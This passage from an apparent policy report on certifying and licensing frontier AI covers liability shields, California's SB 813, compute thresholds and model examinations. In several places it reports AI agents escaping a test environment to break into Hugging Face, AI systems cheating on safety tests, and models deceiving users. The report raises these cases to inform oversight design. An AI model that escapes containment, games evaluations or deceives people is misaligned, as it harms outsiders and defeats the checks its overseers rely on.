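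Governments, unlike most buyers, have reason to care about harm to all their citizens. If $60 million of the firm's uncertified sales were to public bodies, and those bodies stopped buying uncertified systems, the firm would earn $790 million without the certificate and $800 million with it, just enough to make certification worthwhile. The effect depends on the government's share of sales, so it will be weak for a developer that sells mainly to consumers.

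Arbel would give certified firms priority for government contracts and offer their customers a tax credit, for example 10% of the price. If the firm could raise its prices by the full credit, certification would bring in another $100 million and easily pay for itself. Taxpayers would spend $100 million to prevent $170 million of harm, which may be a good bargain. Arbel also argues that rewards are politically easier than mandates in the United States. But the firm wouldn't bear the external cost, because taxpayers would be paying it to prevent the harm it causes.

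### The trouble with a pass mark

Most certificates have a single pass mark, so a system that barely passes gets the same reward as one that passes easily. If a certified firm spent another $10 million on a measure the standard does not require, and this cut the remaining harm from $80 million to $40 million, society would gain $30 million. But a firm fully shielded from liability would gain nothing from the measure, so it would refuse to spend the money.

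If the firm were liable for half the harm, the extra measure would save it $20 million in damages, so the firm would adopt the measure. It would still want the certificate, because it would earn $770 million after paying for the standard, the extra measure and the remaining $20 million in damages, compared with $750 million under strict liability without a certificate. A partial shield can therefore attract the firm to certification and still give it a reason to do more than the standard requires.

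The measure pays for itself only if the firm bears at least a quarter of the harm. Under the ordinary liability in the example, the firm pays $50 million of $250 million, or a fifth. The measure would then save it $8 million, less than the measure costs, so the firm would refuse to adopt it with or without a liability shield. Keeping certified firms liable is therefore useful only if the courts make them pay enough, and a shield does the most damage where they already do.

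An examiner could instead add the measure to the standard. This is better for measures that everyone knows, but the developer will often know of a cheap improvement that the examiner does not. A ban without liability has the same limitation, because permission to sell is worth as much to a firm that just passes as to the safest firm.

In 2025, California legislators considered SB 813, a bill that would have given developers a defence against lawsuits if a private body had certified their systems. The state Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that draft, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), warned of a "check-the-box" approach in which certified developers would have little economic reason to look for new risks.

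The draft shielded both the developer of a certified system and the companies using it, unless their misconduct was intentional. The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software and puts its vehicles on the road anyway. If a pedestrian died, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The committee also thought companies would avoid examining certified systems too closely, since knowing about a danger might make the harm look intentional. If so, a full shield would discourage companies from looking for dangers as well as from fixing them.

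Offering more than one grade can soften the effect of a single pass mark. A 2026 draft of the Californian bill, summarised in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813*, would have created a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", but the enacted law does not contain them. With two grades, the firm in the example would adopt the $10 million measure if the higher grade brought in more than $10 million of extra sales. This again depends on buyers or governments valuing the higher grade.

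### When safety moves into the design

Developers can make a model safer by removing instructions for making pathogens from the training data, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, or adding a separate filter to check the finished model's inputs and outputs. A filter is often the quickest to add, but anyone who obtains the model's files can run the model without it. If developers know the standard before training, they have the chance to remove dangerous data and train the model to refuse.

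Planning ahead may also be cheaper. Suppose adding safeguards to a finished model costs $200 million, but the firm could meet the same standard for $120 million by preparing from the start. It would then earn $880 million with the certificate and $850 million without it, so it would certify under ordinary liability, which was not a strong enough incentive when certifying cost $200 million.

This works only if the standard stays put. If the examiners changed it during training and made the early work useless, the firm would have to pay $200 million for late safeguards on top of the $120 million it had already spent. A firm that needs the certificate in any case would compare an average cost of

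$120m + (chance of a change × $200m)

with the $200 million cost of waiting. Once the chance of a change exceeds 40%, waiting is cheaper, and the safety work goes back to the end of the project.

AI standards will have to change as the technology does, so a regulator can't promise to leave them alone. Cihon and colleagues recommend emphasising requirements of lasting value, such as ethics training for developers, and updating technical requirements as needed. Ethics training is a stable requirement, but a regulator learns very little from it about whether a particular model is dangerous. It might be better to keep the goal the same for several years, for instance that a model must not help a novice make a pathogen, while updating the tests for it.

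The examiner also has to test for something that good design improves. If the examiner tests only the finished service, a model with a filter that blocks the test questions could pass as easily as a model that never learned the dangerous material. Testing the model with its filters turned off would reward developers for making the model itself safer. This is especially relevant to a model that the developer plans to publish for download, since users can remove the filters themselves.

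Products sometimes change to meet a known standard. Arbel reports that after the United States offered tax advantages for energy-efficient products, Korean appliance makers, Japanese car makers and Chinese makers of solar panels redesigned their products to qualify. This is encouraging, but nobody can measure an AI system's safety as reliably as an inspector can measure a refrigerator's electricity use.

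The size of the reward also affects who gets resources inside the company. According to Arbel, OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but later gave it 1% to 2%. A safety team that has to argue for resources on principle will often lose to a team with a product to launch. If the product can't launch without a certificate, the product team also needs the safety team's work.

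### Building to the test

Developers may spend their money on passing the test instead of making the system safer. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software in diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and reduce pollution during it. An AI developer could similarly train a model to refuse questions resembling those in a known safety test, while the model still answered equally dangerous questions that were worded differently. The developer might do this without meaning to cheat, by repeatedly choosing the version with the best score.

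Cihon and colleagues describe two ways certification can fail. A firm may get a certificate without meeting the criteria, or it may meet criteria that don't achieve the scheme's purpose. Better inspection helps only with the first problem. As an example of the second, they give a rule requiring developers to use a dataset chosen for its demographic diversity. Once a better dataset became available, the rule would hold systems back even if every developer followed it honestly.

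AI safety tests seem particularly vulnerable to the second problem. Arbel notes that scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become generally more capable, so a developer can present a more powerful model as a safer one. BSA, a software industry association, objected to SB 813 partly because the bill might favour particular methods and benchmarks too early. The objection is reasonable, even though the industry has an interest in avoiding strict tests, because a bad benchmark does more damage once a law attaches a reward to it.

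The AI system may also try to cheat on the test, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. An examiner therefore has to check for cheating by both the system and the developer.

Secret test questions help with some of this. A learner driver knows which skills the examiner will check but not the route, so the best preparation is to learn to drive. An AI regulator could publish the dangers it tests for and keep the questions secret. Liability also helps, because damages depend on the harm that happens and not on the test score. This is one reason to be careful about letting a certificate remove liability.

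### The case for a full safe harbour

Schwartzstein and Shleifer make the main argument for removing liability completely, which is that courts can make mistakes. The argument is strongest when a product benefits society more than it benefits its seller. In their example, a company is deciding whether to build a nuclear power station. A station with a safe design doesn't need extra precautions, but after an accident a court might wrongly decide that it did, and fear of such a judgment may stop the company from building.

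A regulator can examine designs beforehand and limit the liability of companies whose designs it finds safe. If the regulator never mistakes an unsafe design for a safe one, these companies should have no liability. If it does make such mistakes, the right level of liability depends on whether an unsafe design built without the precautions would still do more good than harm. If it would, the companies should still have no liability. Otherwise, Schwartzstein and Shleifer would reduce damages but not abolish them, which would keep some unsafe designs from being built without discouraging safe ones.

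They suggest that a full safe harbour might suit some medicines with very high social benefits, but not cars or aircraft. The US Supreme Court, by contrast, decided in 2008 that approval by the Food and Drug Administration protects medical device makers from injury claims, and in 2009 that such approval does not protect drug makers.

In the earlier example, a full safe harbour would not lead to any additional activity, because the firm would sell its system under every rule in the table. It would only remove the firm's reason to take the $10 million measure. The argument for a safe harbour is therefore weak here, even though the uncertified system is worth $650 million to society. The argument applies much better to a start-up that expects to earn $20 million from a useful product and fears losing $30 million to mistaken judgments.

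The model is of little help with the $10 million measure, because its firms have only one precaution, which they either take or don't. Schwartzstein and Shleifer say in a footnote that letting firms choose how much precaution to take would change the exact design of the best rule but not the intuition behind it. They also leave out firms that can't pay damages. These omissions probably matter more for frontier AI than for most industries, since developers are still discovering new precautions and may be unable to pay for the harm they cause.

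Whether to keep some liability for a frontier model depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is, which Schwartzstein and Shleifer's argument can't settle. If the risk is tiny, lawsuits might keep a valuable product off the market. But if it is substantial, a carelessly built model may do more harm than good on average, and their own reasoning then supports keeping some liability.

### How the liability proposals compare

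In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), Matthew Scherer proposed combining certification with liability. An agency would certify AI systems but could not ban uncertified ones. Someone harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence. The designers, manufacturers and sellers of an uncertified commercial system would be strictly liable, and the victim could collect full damages from any of them.

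Scherer's scheme comes close to the third row of the table, except that certified firms keep some liability. If negligence suits cost the certified firm $20 million, it would still earn $780 million, compared with $750 million uncertified. It would also have to consider that a court might find it negligent for skipping the $10 million measure. The scheme is weakest against firms with few assets, which have less to fear from strict liability. Making sellers liable too helps, because a large company distributing a small developer's system would risk its own money.

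Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has advised the White House on AI, proposed a different arrangement in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies authorised by the government would set safety and security standards, audit developers periodically and certify those that complied. Developers could choose whether to take part. Those that did would not be liable in tort when customers misused their models to harm others, but would lose this protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

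Ball compares AI developers to telephone companies, which don't compensate the victims of fraud committed by phone. He does not extend the protection to harm that a developer causes through its own use of a model, including when a model escapes a test environment and harms outsiders. OpenAI could therefore still have been sued over the Hugging Face break-in even if it had been certified.

An opt-in liability shield is worth only as much to a developer as the liability it removes. In the example, exemption from $50 million of ordinary liability was not enough to persuade the firm to spend $200 million on meeting a standard. If courts rarely held developers responsible for their customers' misuse, the shield Ball proposes would be worth even less. A risk-averse developer might pay more than its expected damages to avoid court, but a scheme that relies on this could certify only firms that already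 met the standard. Scherer's proposal avoids the problem by imposing heavier liability on uncertified firms.

Ball doubts that liability does much to prevent catastrophes, because a company may ignore a risk so large that it would be ruined regardless. This argument, like the earlier one about judgment-proof firms, does not justify a shield against harms that a company could pay for, where liability works best. Ball suggests the option of limiting the full shield to harms below some threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Large developers could pay considerably more than that, so the threshold would restore liability for many accidents that they could afford and would want to avoid.

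SB 813 started close to Ball's idea, but later drafts moved away from it. The March 2025 draft gave developers of certified systems a defence against claims for injury and property damage. After criticism from the Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that would benefit only the developer. A court would assume that the developer had taken due care unless the victim produced evidence to the contrary. Later drafts dropped the presumption too.

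Governor Gavin Newsom signed the weaker version of the bill on 9 September 2026, although LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the bill as having failed. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to have an audit, and failing to follow one of its standards does not by itself make anyone liable. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under one of the standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

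Mondaq's legal summary calls the exact meaning of this clause unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause refers to performing an audit but doesn't mention the result. Presumably, if an audit found a serious flaw and the developer ignored it, the audit would hurt the developer's case. The clause may change little in practice. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the original shield, argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good safety standards.

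Connecticut seems to offer a somewhat stronger reward. Its governor signed an AI law on 14 May 2026 that sets up a pilot programme starting on 1 July 2027, according to BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems. The state may approve up to five independent verifiers. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) says the pilot will test whether third parties can help ensure compliance with state AI and data privacy laws. LawAI says certification would help companies in court without shielding them entirely. Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* calls the programme a voluntary safe harbour that gives participants a presumption. If this resembles the presumption California dropped, a certified company would start a lawsuit with an advantage the victim could overcome.

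| Scheme | What a certified or audited developer gets | What other developers face |
|---|---|---|
| Scherer's proposal | Victims must prove negligence | Strict liability |
| Ball's proposal | No liability for customers' misuse, with exceptions | Ordinary liability |
| SB 813, March 2025 draft | A defence against all but intentional misconduct | Ordinary liability |
| SB 813 as signed | An audit counts as evidence in court | Ordinary liability |
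| Connecticut's pilot | Help in court, short of a full shield | Ordinary liability |

California's law weakens developers' care the least, but it also gives them the least reason to seek an audit. A developer that thinks an audit would cut its expected damages from $50 million to $40 million will not spend $200 million to meet a demanding standard. It might pay for a cheap audit against a standard it already meets, which would give courts and buyers some information without making the system much safer. Connecticut's pilot could show whether a stronger reward attracts developers that would otherwise have done less, but only if the evaluation compares participants with developers that stayed out.

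A law can require developers to take part, which removes the need to attract them. LawAI reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would make the largest frontier developers hire licensed verifiers to audit how they manage risk.

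## What needs a licence, and at what stage

A law that makes certification compulsory has to define what needs a certificate, and that definition determines which external costs the law covers. For example, OpenAI was using the agents internally in both of the 2026 break-ins, so a law that only required approval before release would not have covered either use.

### Models, developers and data centres

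*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that countries license models, developers and data centres separately. A model would need a licence if its training took more than a set amount of computing, for example 10²⁴ FLOP. Before creating it, the developer would tell the regulator what training method, data and hardware it planned to use. The developer or a third party would assess the dangers. The regulator would then set conditions for access to the finished model, such as security measures against copying and unauthorised retraining.

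A model licence suits harm that comes from what a model can do, whoever runs it. If a model can explain how to make a pathogen, the regulator can insist on a fix before any outsider has access. A model licence suits the Hugging Face break-in less well, since the fault may have been in the test environment.

Trager and colleagues propose that a developer would need its own licence once it trained models with more than a certain amount of computing power, but they give no figure. The developer would have to show that its systems were secure, follow guidance on sharing models, and document that it had obeyed the rules in the past. An examiner with access to the whole laboratory could have checked how OpenAI isolated its agents.

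Data centres with more than, say, 1,000 high-end chips would also need a licence. The operator could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers or for unlicensed projects. It would have to account for every such chip it bought, protect its customers' models from theft, and report customers who trained frontier models. This licence would prevent little harm directly, apart from theft, but it would make the other two licences much harder to avoid.

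The example thresholds for models and data centres are fairly consistent with each other. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, roughly the rate of the best chips of 2023. A centre with 1,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days but would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶. A regulator concerned only with models above 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore exempt many more data centres. A developer might still split its training among several small centres, so Trager and colleagues suggest considering how close together the chips are and how fast their connections are.

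*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, proposes that regulation focus mainly on developers. It takes no position on whether they should need a licence. Requirements under its framework could range from publishing information to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo.

Some argue that many dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a powerful algorithm from a careless developer, or an employee might sabotage the developer's safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one. A developer might own a very capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model with some. Either could be fairly safe alone, but an examiner who looked at them one at a time would miss the danger of combining them.

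Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to license the drug. A bank's failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so governments supervise the bank. An AI service is more like the financial product, because the developer keeps changing it and has to defend it against new attacks.

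Regulating the developer also avoids having to decide when an altered model counts as a new one. Developers constantly retrain models, combine them and connect them to other software. Requiring a new licence for every small change would be unworkable, but a licence that ignored changes would soon be out of date. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have developers report any new dangerous capabilities at regular intervals and before any major decision that might create them.

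The July break-in supports their case, but a well-run company can still build a dangerous model, and licensing the company gives no assurance that its next model will be safe. Nor does it stop people from downloading a published model and retraining it. A model licence can at least stop the developer from publishing the model. For catastrophic harm, it seems sensible to examine both the laboratory and its most capable models.

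### Licensing particular uses

A government can instead regulate what people do with AI, as the European Union's AI Act does for uses it calls high-risk. These include ranking job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and marking exams. A bad hiring system often harms applicants, who neither chose nor bought it, so regulating uses covers external costs that a test for pathogen knowledge would miss.

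Before selling software that ranks applicants, a developer will have to manage its risks, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. It must then check the system against these requirements in a conformity assessment. If the system passes, the developer signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark found on many European products, and registers the system in an EU database.

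These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

For most of the listed uses, the developer assesses its own system. Selling the system without the assessment will be illegal, but no official or outside examiner has to agree that it passed, so this is a compulsory declaration and not a licence. Many medical devices that contain AI do need an outside examiner, as do some biometric systems if the developer has not followed recognised standards. In those cases the examiner's certificate works as a licence and must be renewed after at most four or five years, depending on the kind of system.

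China's system is closer to a licence for all the services it covers. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public tests it and sends the results to the provincial internet regulator, which runs its own checks before the national regulator accepts the filing. A 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers ask the chatbot at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The chatbot may refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of harmless questions, so a developer can't pass by making it refuse everything.

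A 90% pass rate may be good enough for offensive remarks, but it would be far too low for instructions to make a virus. The questions also cover political content that the Chinese government wants to suppress. A government that can withhold a licence because of a chatbot's answers can use that power for censorship as well as safety, which is a reason to define the relevant harms narrowly in law. The system also exempts models that a company does not release, so it does not cover the kind of harm that OpenAI's agents did.

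Rules about how AI is used can burden many people. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected decisions such as hiring. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed both, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The EU avoids some of this burden by placing most of the duties on the system's supplier. But neither approach can do much about a model that deceives its users, because users are poorly placed to detect the deception.

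### How a compute threshold wears out

A law that covers models needs a way to identify the dangerous ones before anyone has tested them. Most proposals use training compute, because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an inspector can check it. The thresholds in use differ by a factor of 100. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates how many models the two higher thresholds would cover.

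| Threshold | Where it appears | What it triggers | Models above it, April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Trager and colleagues' example | A licence | No estimate | No estimate |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | Notice to the Commission, evaluation, incident reports | About 30 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California, New York and Illinois | Mainly safety frameworks and incident reports | 2 | 45 to 148 |

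The ranges are 90% confidence intervals. Kumar and Manning projected them from models released between 2017 and 2023, using a database of notable models that leaves out many smaller ones, so the true numbers could be higher. But no country would regulate all of these models, because some will never be offered there. A regulator that planned for 30 applicants under the EU threshold might still have to deal with well over 100 within four years.

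A fixed threshold can also cover too little, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes approving frontier models the way the United States approves aircraft, gives the example of Gopher, the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). By late 2023, a model with only 7 billion outperformed it on a common test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the trend from later models that matched an earlier one with less computing, but it has too little data to show whether the trend is the same for small and large models.

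Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, and the computing needed to match its performance falls by two-thirds each year.

| Year | Computing needed to match the model | Thresholds that still cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ |
| 2027 | 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ |
| 2028 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ |
| 2029 | 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ |
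| 2030 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ |
| 2031 | 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP | None |

A developer could build an equally capable model without a licence in 2027 under the American threshold, in 2029 under the European one and in 2031 under the lowest. In general, if C is the computing that the model needs today, T is the threshold and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the threshold stops covering the model after

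log(C/T) ÷ log(r) years.

With r equal to 3, a threshold ten times lower keeps the model covered for about two more years. A threshold based on the cost of training would stop covering it sooner, because each operation also gets cheaper. If the model cost $300 million to train in 2026 and the price of computing fell by a quarter in a year, matching it in 2027 would cost $75 million. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

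A regulator updating the threshold has reasons to move it in either direction. To keep covering the same capability in this example, it would have to cut the threshold to a third each year. But to keep roughly the same number of applicants, it would have to raise the threshold in line with the size of new models, which Kumar and Manning say grows four to five times a year. Starting from 10²⁶, two years of cuts would lower the threshold to about 1.1 × 10²⁵, while two years of fourfold increases would raise it to 1.6 × 10²⁷, more than 100 times as high.

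Kumar and Manning also consider a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. This threshold would suit a regulator worried mainly about dangers nobody has seen before, which are most likely to appear in the newest models. It would be a poor way to control models that can help with biological weapons, because such a model would no longer need a licence once the largest training run was more than ten times its size, even though it would be just as dangerous.

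Training compute is also becoming a worse guide to capability. OpenAI's o1 models, released in 2024, do better on many tasks when they use more computing power after training to work through a question. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that the small version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below 10²⁶ FLOP, yet it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They also ask what should count as training, since a developer might use one model to write training material for another, restart a run that crashed, or try a technique that fails. The law would have to say which of these to include, and companies near the threshold would have an incentive to argue for the smallest total.

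### Spending, revenue and tested capability

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They expect this figure to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. A company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, but courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one. With so few companies at the frontier, such a division would probably be obvious.

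California and New York use a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue to decide which developers face their heavier duties. Revenue is easy to check, but this test can miss a laboratory that spends billions of dollars of investors' money before it sells much. A threshold based on research spending would cover that laboratory, but neither test would cover a small company that cheaply matched last year's frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach could fall short if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and say they have no very good answer for developers behind the frontier.

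Testing for dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but the results usually come too late to decide whether training needs a licence. There is still no agreement on how to measure some of the dangers, such as a tendency to deceive. Requiring a licence when a developer finds a dangerous capability also gives developers a reason not to test for it.

A regulator could reduce these problems by requiring outside testing of every model above a low compute threshold, then using the results to decide which models need a full licence before release. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, so the test would have to be quick and cheap. But developers of dangerous models would no longer escape the licence requirement merely by being small, and a large model that proved harmless could be released without most of the paperwork.

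### One model through an aircraft-style approval

*Certified Safe* sets out how a model licence might work from planning to deployment. It borrows from the type certificate, which the US Federal Aviation Administration gives an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. A developer planning to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would first discuss the design with the regulator and report how much computing it will use. It would need approval before training because the model is above the threshold of 10²⁶. The regulator could also require approval for a model just below the threshold, or one with an unusual design, which would help with the erosion problem but make the system less predictable.

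The developer then applies for permission to train. It describes the model, the data, the timetable, the safety measures and the security of the data centre. It also predicts how well the model will score on tests at several points during training. A board of officials and independent experts checks the application. If the prediction is too high, the developer has to pay for security it doesn't need. If it is too low, the board may halt training when the scores come in. The board would be likely to do this if the model was already among the world's best a third of the way through training and still improving fast.

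While the model trains, the regulator leads the drafting of requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment for each one to show that the model meets it. Aircraft rules can be very specific. One requires emergency lights to stay on for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. A new aircraft design may also need extra rules, and the Airbus A380 had 32. An AI model with a new ability, such as using the internet without help, would likewise get extra requirements.

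After training, the developer runs the experiments. The regulator has full access to the model, repeats some of the experiments without announcing which, and can add tests of its own. Suppose the model refuses to help with pathogens when it runs on the developer's servers, but anyone with the model's files could remove the refusals in an afternoon. The developer could change the model, which would mean repeating many of the tests, or ask permission to offer it only through its own servers. The final document lists the permitted uses, and every other use is illegal.

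After approval, the regulator continues to test the model, collect incident reports and inspect the company. The repeated tests matter because people find new ways to get more out of old models. For example, prompting a model to write out its reasoning step by step improved every sufficiently capable model as soon as researchers discovered the technique. *Certified Safe* does not require regular renewal because the frontier moves so quickly. That is reasonable for a model that its developer will soon replace, but a hospital or a bank may depend on the same model for years. An expiry date would require the developer to show that such a model was still safe.

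The scheme assumed in 2024 that a developer released a new generation every one or two years. Developers now release new versions every few months, so either approval would have to be much faster or most releases would have to count as minor changes to an approved model. This problem led Ball and Ramakrishnan to prefer regulating the developer.

Approval before training comes when the regulator knows least about the model, since it has only the developer's predictions. Early approval is useful mainly against theft, because a spy can steal a model as soon as it exists, and against accidents during training. It also lets the regulator refuse before the developer has spent hundreds of millions of dollars. Once the model is finished, officials will be under great pressure to find a way to approve it. *Certified Safe* allows for starting with approval before release and adding approval before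 training later, when models become more attractive to thieves.

Requiring approval before internal use would do more to prevent break-ins like those of 2026. *Certified Safe* treats use by the developer's own staff as a kind of release that needs permission, and it rates secret internal use as one of the hardest problems for the scheme. The Hugging Face attack points to another problem, because it came from a test of hacking skill that went wrong, and a licensing authority would require similar tests. The scheme calls for a protected environment for dangerous experiments, but OpenAI thought it had one, so the regulator would have to check the environment before the tests began.

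The comparison with aircraft is weakest in writing the requirements. Aviation officials know what to ask for because they have decades of accidents to learn from, while an AI regulator would have to imagine most of the ways a model could do harm. *Certified Safe* says there is no complete list of these harms, nor reliable experiments to test for them, and that both need much more research before the scheme could work. Until then, a certificate would show that a model had passed the tests people had thought of, which is much less than an aircraft certificate shows.

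### Whether licences protect the companies that hold them

Many critics of licensing accept that AI needs rules but expect licences to shut out competitors. *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024) is by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees more than three million radio spectrum licences. In his experience, broadcasting licences were meant to encourage competition and a variety of voices, but the industry gradually had those conditions weakened or removed. Licence holders kept a valuable right that newcomers lacked, and they used the income from it to gain political influence.

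This is one official's judgement, but he saw the system from the inside. The comparison with AI is limited because two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place without interfering, so each broadcasting licence excludes someone. A safety licence can work like a driving licence, which the government gives to everyone who passes the test. China's internet regulator had accepted filings for 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, so approval before release has not left that market to a handful of companies.

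Even when the number of licences is unlimited, the cost of applying can exclude small companies. A $20 million application adds 1% to the budget of a developer that spends $2 billion a year and 50% to the budget of one that spends $40 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold would exempt the smaller developer, and the FRONTIER Act also limits its audits to the largest developers. *Certified Safe* rates the burden on small firms as a fairly minor problem. That is plausible while training above 10²⁶ FLOP costs far more than they can afford, but it will become less so as computing gets cheaper and a fixed threshold starts to cover them.

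Small developers are the most likely to be judgment-proof, so exempting them removes the licence requirement from the companies that lawsuits deter least. If a small developer's model is dangerous, it would be better for the government to pay part of the cost of the examination than to waive it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies of this kind in 2023. An exemption is fine for harms that a small company could pay for, because the victims can sue.

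Licensing also delays useful products. Suppose a model is worth $1 billion a month to its users, and an examination delays its release by two months. The delay costs users $2 billion, so if the only danger is a $500 billion accident, the examination has to cut the probability of that accident by at least 0.4 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the regulator does most of its work during training and delays the release by only two weeks, the cost falls to about $0.5 billion and a cut of 0.1 percentage points is enough. This is a good reason for the overlap between training and planning in *Certified Safe*.

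Medical devices need approval in the United States, and Ariel Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first device of a new kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in approval than the devices that followed it. Small firms were less likely to be the first to introduce a new kind of device. But approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, and they fell considerably once the regulator published clear guidelines. An AI regulator could therefore help newcomers by publishing its requirements early, although a frontier model will often be the first of its kind.

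*Regulating the Innovators* (Parker Rogers, 2023) studied what happened when the regulator relaxed its requirements for some types of device. More firms, especially small and inexperienced ones, entered the market and produced more and better inventions. Serious injuries and deaths from faulty devices did not measurably rise. For some of these types they fell, apparently because lighter regulation left the makers more exposed to lawsuits.

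This is strong evidence against licensing products whose harm courts can deal with. It is weaker evidence against licensing frontier models, because a patient with a faulty implant usually knows who made it and the maker can usually pay, which may not be true when a frontier model causes harm. Together with the argument about judgment-proof firms, the evidence favours licensing only a few models, examining those thoroughly, and leaving the rest to ordinary liability.

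Open-weight developers, which publish their models' files for anyone to download, have the strongest complaint about licensing. A licence that required them to monitor every user, or to withdraw a model that later failed a test, would in effect ban them from publishing. *Certified Safe* would also test a model under the conditions of its planned release, so an open model would have to remain safe after an examiner tried to remove its safeguards by retraining it. Few models with dangerous knowledge could pass. Open release carries more risk because the developer cannot undo it, which justifies the stricter test, but only for models capable enough for that risk to matter. The EU already exempts openly published models from some paperwork unless they pose a "systemic risk" under the AI Act.

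The former FCC chairman also raises the opposite problem. Open models are free, useful and easy to modify, so a licence that only the largest companies need would leave a lot of AI uncovered. He compares these models to pirate radio, recalling a station he shut down in a Brooklyn attic that was just a laptop and a cheap transmitter. His own proposal keeps the new agency and the safety standards but drops the licence, so the standards would apply to everyone who offers AI. That would work better against fraud and discrimination, which don't require a frontier model, but it would not help with a model that could do catastrophic harm, because once the files were public the agency would have to search for copies on laptops all over the world.

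## Who examines the system, and whether the certificate can be trusted

Whether a law licenses models, developers or uses, someone has to examine them and decide whether they pass. A mistaken pass can do more damage than having no certificate, because customers and courts may check less carefully once they see one. The risk of a mistaken pass depends on what examiners can see and test, and on whether they lose money by refusing a certificate.

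### One examination from application to renewal

Suppose a developer wants a certificate for a new model that it will sell to the public and use in its own research. The application has to specify which version the examiner will test and which tools the model can use, since a chatbot that can control a computer poses different risks from one that can't. The developer and examiner then agree on which dangers to cover, in this case that a novice might use the model to make a pathogen and that an agent built on it might break out of a test environment.

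The examiner then needs access to more than the finished service. Sending it questions will show whether the model refuses dangerous requests, but not whether it still has the dangerous knowledge. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that auditors should be able to inspect a model's inner workings, retrain it and read the records of its development. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Congress has not passed, would give examiners timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose security rules to protect its trade secrets, but the examiner would have to describe any material limit on access in the report. Describing these limits takes almost no effort and lets readers see what the examiner couldn't check.

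The examiner reads the developer's earlier test results, incident logs and security plans, and visits the laboratory to see whether staff follow the plans. Cihon and colleagues recommend that examiners also gather their own evidence, because an applicant's documents can be misleading. For the second danger, the examiner could try to reach the internet from inside the test environment. OpenAI's documents presumably described its test environment as isolated before its agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face.

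The developer brings the evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms already write them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several arguments a developer could make. The developer could show that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the model would behave well even though it could do harm. The first argument is the easiest to check, but it stops working as models become more capable.

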